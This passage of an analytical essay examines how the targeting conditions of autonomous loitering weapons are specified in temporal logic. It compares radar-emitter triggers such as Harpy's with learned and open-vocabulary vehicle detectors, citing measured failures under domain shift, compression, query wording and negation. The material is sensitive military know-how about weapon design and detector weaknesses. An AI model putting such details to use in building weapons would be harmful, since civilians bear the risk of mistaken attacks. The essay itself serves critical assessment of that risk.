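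Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes a similar argument about older weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. He explains that their designers limited them to specific classes of targets, such as ships or missile launchers. The software compares sensor patterns with a library of approved targets, and the weapon attacks only if it finds a match. A bus whose pattern resembles an entry in the library can therefore still set off an attack, even though nobody approved buses. SIPRI reports that false detections increase significantly in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. Work describes limits on the area and duration of the search as a second restriction.

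### What the symbolic layer does secure

The symbolic layer is worth having even without premise 3. A lawyer who has never trained a network can read the formula, see that the mission refers to vehicles and not to people, and ask what "vehicle" includes. If a single network turned camera images directly into a command to fire, its reviewers would have no list of the things it may attack.

The layer also confines perception to named predicates. In the example, camera images affect the mission only through the predicate "vehicle", so testers know which component to examine. If engineers replace the detector, they have to test the new one, but they can keep their proof that the aircraft fires only when the detector reports a vehicle.

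The largest practical benefit may be being able to add limits that need no learned classifier. Let "inside" mean that the reported object is within an approved area, and "expired" that the deadline has passed. For a rectangular area, "inside" is four inequalities on the object's coordinates, which software can calculate from the aircraft's position, the camera's direction and a terrain map.

Adding these limits takes some care. The obvious step is to add G(engage → (inside ∧ ¬expired)) to the original formula. But if the aircraft then sees a vehicle outside the area, the original formula requires it to engage at once and the new clause forbids it, so the mission fails whatever the aircraft does. The limits have to be part of the condition that ends the wait. Let "target" be short for vehicle ∧ inside ∧ ¬expired. The mission becomes

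(loiter ∧ ¬engage ∧ ¬target) U ((target ∧ engage) ∨ (expired ∧ ¬engage)), together with G(engage → target)

where ∨ means "or". The part about "expired" allows the mission to end without a shot. If it were missing, an aircraft that found nothing and held its fire until the deadline would have violated its specification. The US directive on autonomous weapons contains a similar idea. In the 2023 text, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published with comments, testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. Work quotes the earlier version, under which a weapon that cannot do so must stop or ask an operator.

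With these limits, the aircraft fires only at objects inside the area and only before the deadline, even if the detector mistakes every haystack for a vehicle. Satellite navigation can be wrong, and an enemy can feed it false signals, but planners can allow for ordinary error by drawing the area a little smaller. If they also know that nothing civilian will be in the area during that time, they can conclude, without relying on premise 3, that the aircraft will not attack anything civilian.

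The American CAPTOR mine of 1979 came close to this ideal. It lay in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, partly because there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Avoiding mistakes therefore did not depend on the sound-matching software alone. Areas with these conditions are rarer on land. LOCAAS, a small American weapon designed to hunt missile launchers, could search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library. It passed its tests, but according to Work the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew.

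Limits on area and time also don't identify a particular target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Any tank in the area now satisfies the formula, even if it wasn't part of the formation the commander approved.

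An engineer can use the same method to narrow the conditions under which the detector's output counts. A proposition such as "the object is less than 2 kilometers away and the sun is up" requires a range estimate and a clock. Adding it to "target" stops the aircraft from firing at distances or in darkness where nobody has tested the detector. This makes T(c) ⊆ K easier to defend because C is smaller, though someone still has to test the detector within those conditions.

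### Weapons have always relied on proxies

A defender of the learned detector can object that no weapon has ever sensed a target class directly. The Fido torpedo of 1943 homed in on the sound of a submarine, and the AIM-9 missile, first used in combat in 1958, homes in on heat. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists four systems that have been able, under defined conditions, to select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot: the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air defenses, and loitering munitions of the Harpy type. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, agrees that sensor-triggered weapons have existed for years, but adds that most were defensive and often stood in a fixed place near their operators. On this view, a learned "vehicle" detector is one more proxy, and it is unfair to require it to match the target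 class when heat and sound never did.

Proxies differ in how fully people can write down the triggering condition and check it before use, though the objection is correct that any proxy can be wrong.

The mission of the Israeli Harpy, described in Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), closely resembles the example formula. The Harpy flies to a preset area, circles there and searches for radio signals on frequencies specified in advance. If it finds a match, it dives at the transmitter, with no operator supervising the attack. If the radar switches off, it breaks off the dive and goes back to circling. Its manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous". IAI's description of a later model, the Mini Harpy, is almost the example formula in prose. It "loiters [in] the sky until the threat is detected" and then attacks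 (quoted in Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*).

A simplified labeling rule for the Harpy would be

emitter ∈ L(s) if and only if, in state s, the seeker receives a signal of strength at least p on an approved frequency

The real list of frequencies is not public, and the seeker may also compare other signal features, such as pulse spacing. But frequency and these other features are physical quantities that people can measure without the weapon. An engineer can point a signal generator at the seeker, change the frequency step by step and record where the seeker starts and stops responding. Planners can survey the transmitters in an area and work out which would qualify.

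| | Harpy's "emitter" | Learned "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|
| Written condition | Frequencies and a signal strength | A threshold and often millions of weights |
| Finding its limits | Vary the signal and record the response | Test a sample of images |
| Effect of distance | Calculable, since signal strength falls with the square of distance | Known only from tests at each range |
| Unintended objects that qualify | Decoy transmitters and any civilian radar on an approved frequency | Decoys, and other objects that nobody can list in advance |
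| Intended objects that escape | A radar that is switched off | A truck under a net or at an unfamiliar angle |

The Harpy's trigger set is not fixed either, because a radar leaves it whenever the crew turns off the transmitter. The Harpy can also match a civilian radar, since frequency does not show whether a radar serves an army or an airport. IAI advertises wide frequency coverage, and the more frequencies a user approves, the more transmitters qualify. But a reviewer can discover this problem before launch by comparing the list of frequencies with the civilian radars in the area. A detector's weights are also a complete written description, but nobody can tell from reading them whether a certain make of tractor will count as a vehicle. Someone has to photograph the tractor and run the detector, and the result holds only for those photographs.

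Some engineered criteria are less clear than the Harpy's. Older recognition software often identified tanks by shape and height, and it had trouble with clutter long before anyone used deep learning for the task. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a report that accompanies Watts and Bode's catalogue, lists enemy decoys as another difficulty. It describes a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that triggers an attack, as only ever "a technical approximation" of what the user intends to strike. A stored silhouette is less clear than a frequency but clearer than a neural network. Reviewers can see that it shows a tank, but they cannot easily tell what else will match it against a cluttered background.

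Weapon makers and armed forces seem to have treated these triggers differently. SIPRI found in 2017 that users of loitering weapons able to attack on their own apparently reserved the fully autonomous mode for radars and preferred to keep a human operator involved against armored vehicles. Similarly, the Mini Harpy can attack by itself when it uses its radar seeker, but a human guides it when it uses its camera. The British Brimstone missile is an exception because it can search for armored vehicles by radar without an operator, though only in an area that a human has first checked for civilians and friendly forces.

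In 2017 SIPRI reported that machine learning for target recognition had not gone beyond experimental research. Just Security has since reported that Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator.

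## Detectors with a fixed list of classes

To defend the claim that everything that triggers the detector belongs to the target class, one has to know what triggers it. A closed-set detector is an image model trained to report objects from a list of classes that its developers fix before training. What it reports as a "vehicle" depends on that list, the annotators' instructions, the training images, the training loss, the confidence threshold, and how overlapping boxes are handled. People make all of these choices, sometimes years before a mission and for other purposes, and none of them appear in the mission formula.

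### From a label list to a detection

Developers often build the list from the classes of older datasets. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested public detectors on military footage using only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". For detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, they counted bicycles, boats and airplanes as vehicles, along with cars and trucks. For detectors trained on Objects365, which has a longer class list, they also counted cranes, carriages and hot-air balloons. When they retrained the detectors on VisDrone, a collection of Chinese drone footage, they counted only cars, vans, trucks and buses, and left out everything with two or three wheels. An aircraft flying over a harbor could therefore report a moored boat as a vehicle if it used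 the COCO list, but not if it used the VisDrone list.

The annotators' instructions settle cases that the class list leaves open, such as whether a wreck counts as a vehicle or how to label a blurred shape on the horizon. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) merged the vehicle categories of five drone datasets into one class and then checked every label by hand. They added missing boxes, removed wrong ones, and masked the parts of images that nobody could label reliably. Training treats anything unlabeled as background, so an unlabeled truck teaches the network to ignore similar trucks. In one dataset, the original annotators had tracked only one object per video. The team used a text-driven detector to propose the other boxes and then corrected its proposals, so that dataset's labels partly reflect what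 the detector classified as a vehicle.

A detector's list may include a class that rarely appears in its training images. *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025) describes a drone dataset with 11 classes, including excavators, cranes and tank trucks, but cars far outnumber the rest.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the annotators' labels. For the class of an object, a common loss is −ln p, where p is the score the network gives to the annotator's label. If that label is "vehicle" and its score is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the score is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training minimizes the sum over all labeled examples, so 50,000 cars have far more influence than 50 excavators unless the developers correct for the imbalance. If no training image shows a combine harvester, the loss does not penalize weights for making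 the network call one a vehicle.

The confidence threshold θ is chosen after training, and a good value for one detector may be a bad one for another. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used detectors to label synthetic aerial images. With a lower threshold the detector labeled more things that were not cars, and with a higher one it labeled fewer cars. No value was consistently best across their datasets. They set the minimum score for a reliable example of a car at 0.7 for two of their detectors and 0.95 for the other two. An engineer who replaces a detector and keeps the old θ may therefore change what counts as a vehicle.

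The last step removes duplicates, since many detectors find the same truck several times. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Because the highest-scoring box is always kept, this step cannot switch "vehicle" from true to false. But it can delete the box for one of two trucks parked close together, which matters if the aircraft has to count targets or choose between them. Some newer designs, such as YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, produce one box per object and do not need this step.

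### Objects that are not on the list

A detector can learn to ignore sheds if its training images contain unlabeled sheds. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) explains that the detector learns to treat such objects as a "background" class. But according to *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), no training can teach a system to reject classes that are absent from its training images, and a network that must choose among known classes often gives an unknown object one of their labels with high confidence.

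The arithmetic of the last layer helps to explain this. Many networks compute one raw number z for each class and turn these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

Suppose the classes are "vehicle", "person" and "background", and the network produces the raw numbers 4, 0 and 1 for a combine harvester, which was not in its training data. The score for "vehicle" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 1 + 2.7), or 0.94. Raw numbers of −2, −6 and −5 would give the same score, because only the differences between them count. The scores therefore show which class fits best, but not whether any class fits well. Many newer detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once, but the network still has no training example that would push the harvester's score down.

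The evidence is consistent with the arithmetic. Dhamija and colleagues, cited in *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), found that leading detectors often put unknown objects into known classes with high confidence. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested detectors that had learned from both images and text, giving them a fixed class list. Depending on the detector, misclassifications of objects outside the list were 1.8 to 11.7 times as common as misclassifications of objects on it. In an infrared benchmark, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), drone detectors consistently reported ordinary aircraft as drones, a case close to the military one.

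Engineers can add objects known to cause errors, such as tractors and hulks, to the training images as background. They can also try to measure the network's uncertainty. One method is to run the same image through the network several times, with random parts switched off each time, and check whether the answers agree. The 2017 work used this method with one type of detector, but another team found that it made a different type worse.

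### One detector in two places

A detection's reliability also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of other objects. If 10 of the 1,000 objects in an area are targets, about 32 percent of its detections will be correct. If 200 of the 1,000 are targets, about 92 percent will be correct.

| | 10 targets | 200 targets |
|---|---|---|
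| Other objects | 990 | 800 |
| Targets detected | 9.5 | 190 |
| Other objects flagged | 19.8 | 16 |
| Share of detections that are targets | 32% | 92% |

In the first area, about two detections in three are wrong. In the second, about one in twelve is. The formula, the weights and the threshold are the same in both, and so are the two error rates. With r for the share of targets caught, f for the share of other objects flagged, and π for the share of targets among all objects, the last row is

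rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here the result reaches one half when π is about 2.1 percent. Below that, most detections are mistakes.

Real scenes can be emptier than the first area. Fang and colleagues divided aerial photographs of Utah into squares 14 meters across, and only 1,510 of the 270,557 squares in their test set contained a small vehicle. If a detector had the same 95 and 2 percent rates for squares, only 21 percent of the squares it flagged would contain one. A test set in which a fifth of the objects are targets would not reveal this problem, because about 92 percent of the objects the detector flagged would be targets.

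A higher threshold can increase the share of detections that are correct. Suppose it lowers the share of targets caught to 80 percent and the share of other objects flagged to 0.2 percent. In the area with 10 targets, 80 percent of detections are then correct, but the detector misses two targets on average instead of about half a target. These calculations count each object once, but false alarms accumulate when the aircraft films the same objects frame after frame. The calculations also assume that r and f stay the same from place to place, which measurements contradict.

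### Measured drops in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data used to train or test it. Engineers usually measure its effect in average precision (AP). To compute AP, software ranks all detections in a test set by score and averages the share of correct detections as it moves down the ranking. A detection is correct if its box overlaps an annotator's box enough. AP50 requires an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, and a stricter version averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. AP runs from 0 to 100, but an AP of 50 does not mean that the detector finds half of the vehicles.

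Eker and colleagues trained an infrared vehicle detector on three datasets of drone images, taken mostly from heights of 40 to 120 meters. On the stricter measure, it scored 63.3 on new images from those datasets and 50.8 on a fourth dataset with a similar view of the ground. It scored 25.6 on a fifth dataset, recorded from 5 to 20 meters, where vehicles look larger and the viewing angle differs. Because some images may be harder than others, the team also trained the detector with real infrared images from the fourth and fifth datasets. Its scores on them rose to 67.5 and 52.3, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the drop.

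The new scenes were unfamiliar in other ways besides heat. Eker and colleagues added color photographs of these scenes, converted to gray, to the training images. This raised the scores by 8.5 and 8.1 points, even though the photographs contain no information about temperature. The team attributes a substantial part of the benefit to object sizes, viewpoints, backgrounds and the distribution of annotations. Because annotations are among these factors, a score can fall because the new annotators worked differently, not only because the detector recognizes less.

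A change of region can matter even if the image resolution stays the same. Fang and colleagues trained four detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah, both at 12.5 centimeters per pixel. They repeated the test with detectors trained on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images.

| Detector | AP50 in Utah after training on New Zealand | AP50 in Utah after training on DOTA |
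|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 57.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 71.4 |
| ViTDet | 55.7 | 50.4 |

All four detectors scored at least 25.7 percent higher after training on images from Utah instead of New Zealand. The Utah images show many off-road vehicles on sand and rock, while the New Zealand ones show mainly town traffic. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 scored almost the same after training on the New Zealand images but were 13.8 points apart after training on DOTA, so a ranking of detectors trained on one source of images may not hold for another.

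Detectors that have never trained on military footage do even worse on it. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames that showed tanks, armored carriers, civilian cars and people in France and Norway. The best AP50 on aerial footage without retraining was 18.7, for persons and vehicles together. For objects under 32 by 32 pixels in that footage, no detector reached 10 on the stricter measure. Detectors lost some points even when they found a tank, because annotators included the gun barrel in the box and detectors trained on civilian images left it out, which reduced the overlap. The team also recorded all the aerial footage in France and all the ground footage in Norway, so the comparison between air and ground is also partly a comparison between two places.

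The most recent evidence on sensors and weather comes from related tasks. In the infrared drone benchmark, the camera's automatic contrast adjustment could make a detector abruptly lose its target and not find it again. But changing datasets did not always hurt much, since a model trained on the InfraTec dataset lost very little performance on the FLIR dataset. *Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions* (2026) tests models that recognize a particular vehicle when a drone sees it again. Simulated rain hurt their results more than simulated fog, even though the models had trained for the weather in which they were tested.

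Accuracy can vary widely between videos from the same war. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues applied a classifier to cropped images of military vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. It identified the vehicle type correctly in 81 and 88 percent of the images from two videos, but in only 45 percent from the third. They link the difference to video quality. Their model matched images to text and had no special training for the task, so a dedicated detector might do better. Reporting only an average over the three videos would have hidden the poor result on the third.

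### New versions under the same word

Changing the threshold θ or retraining the detector can change the trigger set without changing the formula's text. Raising θ can only remove objects from the set, and lowering it can only add them, because every image that reaches a higher threshold also reaches a lower one. Retraining can add some objects and remove others.

Liezenga and colleagues retrained all their detectors on the VisDrone drone footage. Retraining made the largest YOLO11 model better on images taken from the air, where its AP50 rose from 13.3 to 18.8, but worse on images taken from the ground, where its AP50 fell from 26.7 to 10.6.

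An update that raises a detector's average accuracy can still introduce new mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an input a negative flip if the old version classified it correctly and the new one does not. The negative flip rate is the fraction of tested inputs that are negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that negative flips are most likely when developers add classes to the list, because the new classes leave less room between the old ones. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model misclassifies deliberately manipulated inputs that its earlier version classified correctly.

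Two versions of one model can disagree even without retraining. Small computers on drones often run a compressed version of a network, in which 8-bit whole numbers replace the original's more precise decimals. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) compared public image classifiers with versions compressed by standard tools, using the same 7,854 photographs. One compressed version of the ResNet 50 network gave a different answer from the original for 4.07 percent of them, about 320 photographs. Its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, because it was right on 102 photographs that the original got wrong and wrong on 114 that the original got right. In the remaining hundred or so cases, both versions were wrong but gave different answers.

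Compression needs a small set of sample images to choose the range of numbers that the 8 bits must cover. Rane compressed ResNet 50 twice with the same tool and settings but different samples of 256 images. The two versions disagreed on 3.44 percent of the photographs. Engineers who compress an approved model again from the same weights may therefore get a slightly different function, and a test that reports only accuracy will not reveal the difference.

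A detector with one broad class, such as "vehicle", should disagree with its compressed version less often than the classifiers in these figures did. Rane tested classifiers with 1,000 possible answers, many of them very similar. In a typical case, the original gave a picture of a dog a score of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and the compressed version reversed the order. Both versions would have agreed if they had only had to decide whether the picture showed a dog. But the disagreements were mostly on images that the original had classified by a narrow margin. For a vehicle detector, those would be objects near the threshold, such as a half-hidden truck or a tractor that looks a little like a tank.

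Compression can also stop a detector from reporting anything. Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *CucumberVision at the Edge*, compressed a detector that finds cucumbers in a greenhouse. It ran more than twice as fast on a small computer but no longer detected any cucumbers. The network's output stored box coordinates and confidence scores on one numerical scale. If coordinates go up to 640 pixels, for example, 8 bits allow steps of 2.5 at the finest, so every score between 0 and 1 rounds to zero and no detection can pass the threshold. Keeping the last part of the network at full precision restored the detections but reduced the gain in speed. On the example mission, such a fault would leave "vehicle" false for the whole flight.

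Other researchers have compressed detectors with little loss of accuracy. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026), a detector for overhead images lost 0.31 points of AP50 in its 8-bit version. Another model lost 3.24 points before any 8-bit rounding, which the researchers attributed to a probable programming fault in the transfer to the new computer. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) reports that some detectors gained up to 0.7 points on a driving dataset after 65 or 70 percent of their parameters were removed. These results are encouraging for small aircraft, but they are averages, and a small average change can conceal many individual ones, such as Rane's 102 corrections and 114 new errors.

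### Freezing a version and testing its successor

An engineer can reply that a unit can notice these changes before they reach an aircraft. It can freeze an approved version, verify its checksum before every flight, and compare any new version with the old one before using it in flight.

Rane's results support and refine this reply. The checksum has to cover the compressed version that runs on the aircraft, together with its threshold and image processing, because the original weights do not determine that version's decisions. The problem largely disappears if the onboard computer is fast enough to run the network at full precision. All 34 strict full-precision conversions in the experiment reproduced every decision of the original, but one tool's default setting rounded some calculations and changed nine decisions of another network.

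Regression testing compares a new version with the old one on stored images, and the choice of images affects how many changed models it detects. Rane selected 200 photographs on which the original model's top two answers had almost equal scores. All 40 converted image models that differed from the original on at least 0.5 percent of the full test set changed at least one answer on these photographs, and the 27 exact conversions changed none. With 200 random photographs, the same test detected 95 percent of the 40. An engineer could build a similar set for "vehicle" from objects that score just above and just below θ.

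Such a test should also include cases that every version must get right. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues propose this for pedestrian detection, where an average can hide a missed person directly in front of the car. In their simulator, recognition quality fell steadily with distance, but they found a setting at which the network detected every pedestrian in the test set within a certain range. For the armed aircraft, these cases might include school buses and ambulances at each permitted distance, and a single detection above θ would be enough to reject the version.

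Freezing a detector keeps its function fixed, and regression testing shows where a new version's outputs differ from the old one's on the stored images. Reviewers can examine those differences whether or not the law requires a new review. However, if the old version mistook tractors for tanks, a new version that makes the same mistake passes the comparison. Freezing the weights also doesn't guarantee stable performance. Eker and colleagues' detector scored 63.3 on one day and 25.6 on another with the same weights. A unit that moves to unfamiliar ground may have to choose between a frozen detector that is poorly suited to the place and a retrained one whose mistakes nobody knows yet.

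More test images narrow the uncertainty but don't remove it. When a conversion changed none of the 7,854 answers, Rane could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate of changes was below 0.04 percent for photographs of the same kind.

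## Detectors that take a text query

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a text query describes, so anyone who can edit the query can change what the detector reports without retraining it or moving its threshold. This avoids having to collect and label thousands of images for each new class. But even with the weights and threshold frozen, editing the query can change when the predicate "vehicle" is true.

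### Comparing a phrase with part of an image

The detector contains two encoders, networks that turn their input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns the query q into a vector t_q. The image encoder turns each region r of the image into a vector v_r. Training on images paired with text adjusts both encoders until a region and a phrase that describes it have vectors pointing in similar directions. If all vectors have length 1, the usual measure of similarity is

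score(r, q) = v_r · t_q = cosine of the angle between v_r and t_q

Most detectors rescale this number to a confidence between 0 and 1. The labeling rule is then the familiar one, with the query as an extra ingredient:

vehicle ∈ L(s) if and only if the image taken in s has a region r with score(r, "vehicle") ≥ θ

Grounding DINO, released in 2023, is a well-known early example. It uses the query while processing the image, rather than only comparing the two at the end. Google released OWLv2, an enlarged version of the earlier OWL-ViT, the same year. YOLO-World (2024) was designed to run in real time. Meta's SAM 3 (2025) outlines every object that matches a short phrase and separately computes whether the phrase matches anything in the image. Researchers have also used general vision-language models, which take images and text and output text, as detectors. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) reports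 that these were too slow for real-time detection and no more accurate than specialized detectors.

### "Vehicle", "truck" and "military vehicle"

Let f_q(x) be the highest score that any region of image x receives for query q. Even if nobody touches the weights or θ, each query has its own trigger set:

T_q(c) = {o : f_q(img(o, c)) ≥ θ}

A detector can report a truck but no vehicle, even though every truck is a vehicle, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the "truck" set is part of the "vehicle" set. As an invented example, suppose the vectors for the two words are 40 degrees apart, and the vector for a truck on a road is 10 degrees from "truck" and 50 degrees from "vehicle". The cosine scores are 0.98 and 0.64, so with θ at 0.7 the detector reports only the truck.

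Changing θ would not fix this. A threshold of 0.7 accepts every vector in a cone extending about 46 degrees from the query's vector. The cones for "truck" and "vehicle" have the same width but different axes, so neither can lie inside the other, and some vectors will always pass for "truck" but fail for "vehicle". Only tests can establish whether photographs of real trucks produce such vectors. Detectors that mix text and image earlier, such as Grounding DINO, do not have this simple geometry.

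"Military vehicle" raises another difficulty, because "military" describes who uses a vehicle, which a picture may not show. As with a perfect decoy, no query can separate an army pickup from a farmer's pickup that looks the same. The word probably makes the detector favor regions that resemble pictures with "military" in their captions, such as vehicles with green paint or camouflage patterns, but a farmer's pickup may also be green.

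### How much the wording matters

*LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) measures how detection changes when only the query's wording changes. For the class "bicycle", the equivalent queries include "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". Thakur and Singhal treated "vehicle" separately, as a broader query that should give different results. They tested four detectors on 800 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 1,000 images from LVIS, which has more classes, including rare objects. Each set covered 30 classes, and the detectors searched for a class only in images that contained it.

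The table gives AP50 for the best and the worst equivalent wording of each class, averaged over the classes.

| Detector | COCO, best wording | COCO, worst wording | LVIS, best wording | LVIS, worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Tiny) | 83.8 | 60.4 | 64.9 | 35.0 |
| OWL-ViT | 67.7 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| OWLv2 | 80.2 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 68.7 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 55.6 | 42.7 |

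Grounding DINO and YOLO-World have almost the same average over all wordings on COCO, 75.2 and 75.8, but an unlucky choice of words lowers Grounding DINO's score far more. OWLv2 loses only about five points on either set, so text queries don't inherently make a detector highly sensitive to wording. All four detectors date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may be even less sensitive. Two people checked whether the 313 supposedly equivalent queries really were equivalent and natural. Seven failed, and leaving them out did not change the order of the detectors by gap.

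With a fixed threshold, the wording of a query can determine whether an object is detected, even when the detector locates it correctly. Thakur and Singhal show a photograph of a person at a food truck. OWL-ViT draws the same box around the person for both "person" and "human", but the score is 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". At a threshold of 0.10, only "person" produces a detection, so a mission clause forbidding engagement whenever "human" is true would not prevent an attack in this scene.

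One remedy is to run several wordings and combine the results. Thakur and Singhal tried four ways to combine them, and each helped in some cases, but none was best for every detector and dataset. On an armed aircraft, the choice of method would also depend on the proposition. Counting an object as a target only if every wording clears the threshold shrinks the trigger set, which helps keep out objects outside the target class. For "person" in a clause that forbids firing, the safer rule is to accept a detection from any wording.

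Queries with attributes need a different kind of test, since a good detector should respond differently to "bicycle" and "small bicycle". Thakur and Singhal therefore exclude their 150 COCO queries with attributes or contexts from the main score. The detector also has to attach the attribute to the right object. Quartey points out that a detector can recognize books reliably and still pick the wrong one when the user asks for the red book on the table.

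### Queries with "not", and objects that aren't there

A detector may misread a query that contains a negation, such as "vehicle that is not an ambulance". *What "Not" to Detect* reports that detectors tend to treat a negated description as if it were an affirmative one. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in vision-language models. Their paper, *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, describes a test of 79,000 examples from images, videos and medical data. In one task, models retrieve images that contain some objects but not others. In another, they choose the right caption from several that may include negations. The models often did no better than chance. The team also retrained CLIP, a model that compares images with text, on millions of artificial captions with negations, so this weakness may shrink as training data improve.

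Using a formula helps because an engineer can give the detector two plain queries and leave the "not" to the logic, as in vehicle ∧ ¬ambulance. LTL always evaluates the negation correctly. Since the formula has no variables for objects, ¬ambulance is false whenever any ambulance is in view, even if the aircraft is aiming at a tank next to it. This errs on the side of holding fire. But the exclusion depends on how reliably the detector finds ambulances. If it misses an ambulance and also reports it as a vehicle, the formula permits the attack.

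A related weakness is recognizing that an object is absent. Many models that locate an object from a description were trained only on examples in which the object was present. According to *What "Not" to Detect*, they still operate as if the target exists, so they struggle to reject a description that matches nothing in the image. Newer benchmarks require a detector to determine whether the object is present as well as where it is, and accuracy is low on their examples of absence and negation. Most images from an aircraft loitering over farmland contain no target, so its detector has to reject the query repeatedly. Thakur and Singhal's main scores do not cover this situation because they come from images in which the object is present.

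### Asking a vision-language model whether a proposition is true

A vision-language model can also evaluate a proposition directly, without boxes or detection scores. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, used one as the labeling function for a robot's planner. Their software sends the model the current images and a list of statements such as "the table has no objects on top". It instructs the model to label each statement True, False or Unknown, using Unknown only when the relevant objects are out of sight or it cannot determine the value. The software treats Unknown as False.

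Treating Unknown as False is harmless in some formulas and dangerous in others. If the model outputs Unknown for "vehicle", the aircraft keeps loitering. But suppose the mission includes G(engage → ¬civilians), which forbids engagement while "civilians" is true, and the model outputs Unknown for "civilians" because smoke hides the street. Unknown becomes False, so ¬civilians becomes true and the formula allows the aircraft to engage. Keeping Unknown as a third value would avoid this, but the planner would then need a way to plan with it.

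Athalye and colleagues also use the model to propose the vocabulary. The model generates candidate statements from a few human demonstrations of a task, usually more than a hundred, including at least one synonym and one antonym for each. An optimization procedure then keeps the few that are most useful for planning and that the model labels most reliably. Using data to select between synonyms such as "next to" and "touching" is a sensible way to handle sensitivity to wording. People still write the propositions that define the goal, but many of the others are selected automatically.

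The team tested the method on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and counted an attempt as successful if the system produced a correct plan. After six demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table, it succeeded in all 15 attempts with new objects, rooms or goals. After ten demonstrations with a juicer, it succeeded in 10 of 15. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts with the table and 5 of 15 with the juicer. All five of the method's failures on the robot, and most of those in simulation, happened because the method's own vision-language model gave a proposition the wrong truth value.

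Athalye and colleagues used GPT-4o in simulation and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the robot. Stronger models now exist, but switching to one would leave other features of the design unchanged. After the first step, the model's input includes the previous image, the robot's last action and the model's own earlier answers, so the same image can receive different labels depending on what came before. The software also sends all propositions in one request. Athalye and colleagues expect that separate requests would be more accurate but much slower. To find out when "vehicle" is labeled true, a tester would have to vary the history and the accompanying propositions as well as the image. The method also assumes that the relevant objects are present at the start and remain visible, which does not hold for an aircraft searching for a target.

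### Defining a proposition by example images

The query need not be text. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define a proposition by its closeness to reference images. An encoder turns each reference image into a vector, or embedding, and these vectors form the set Z. If z is the embedding of the current camera image and d measures distance, the typical proposition is

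p is true if and only if min d(z, g) ≤ ε, taken over all g in Z

A proposition p is true when the current image is within distance ε of at least one reference image. The logic combines such propositions with the same operators as LTL. In one example, p stands for "the gripper is not holding the object" and ε is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. p is true in the first three frames and false in the last, where the gripper has grasped the object, so G p is false for this sequence.

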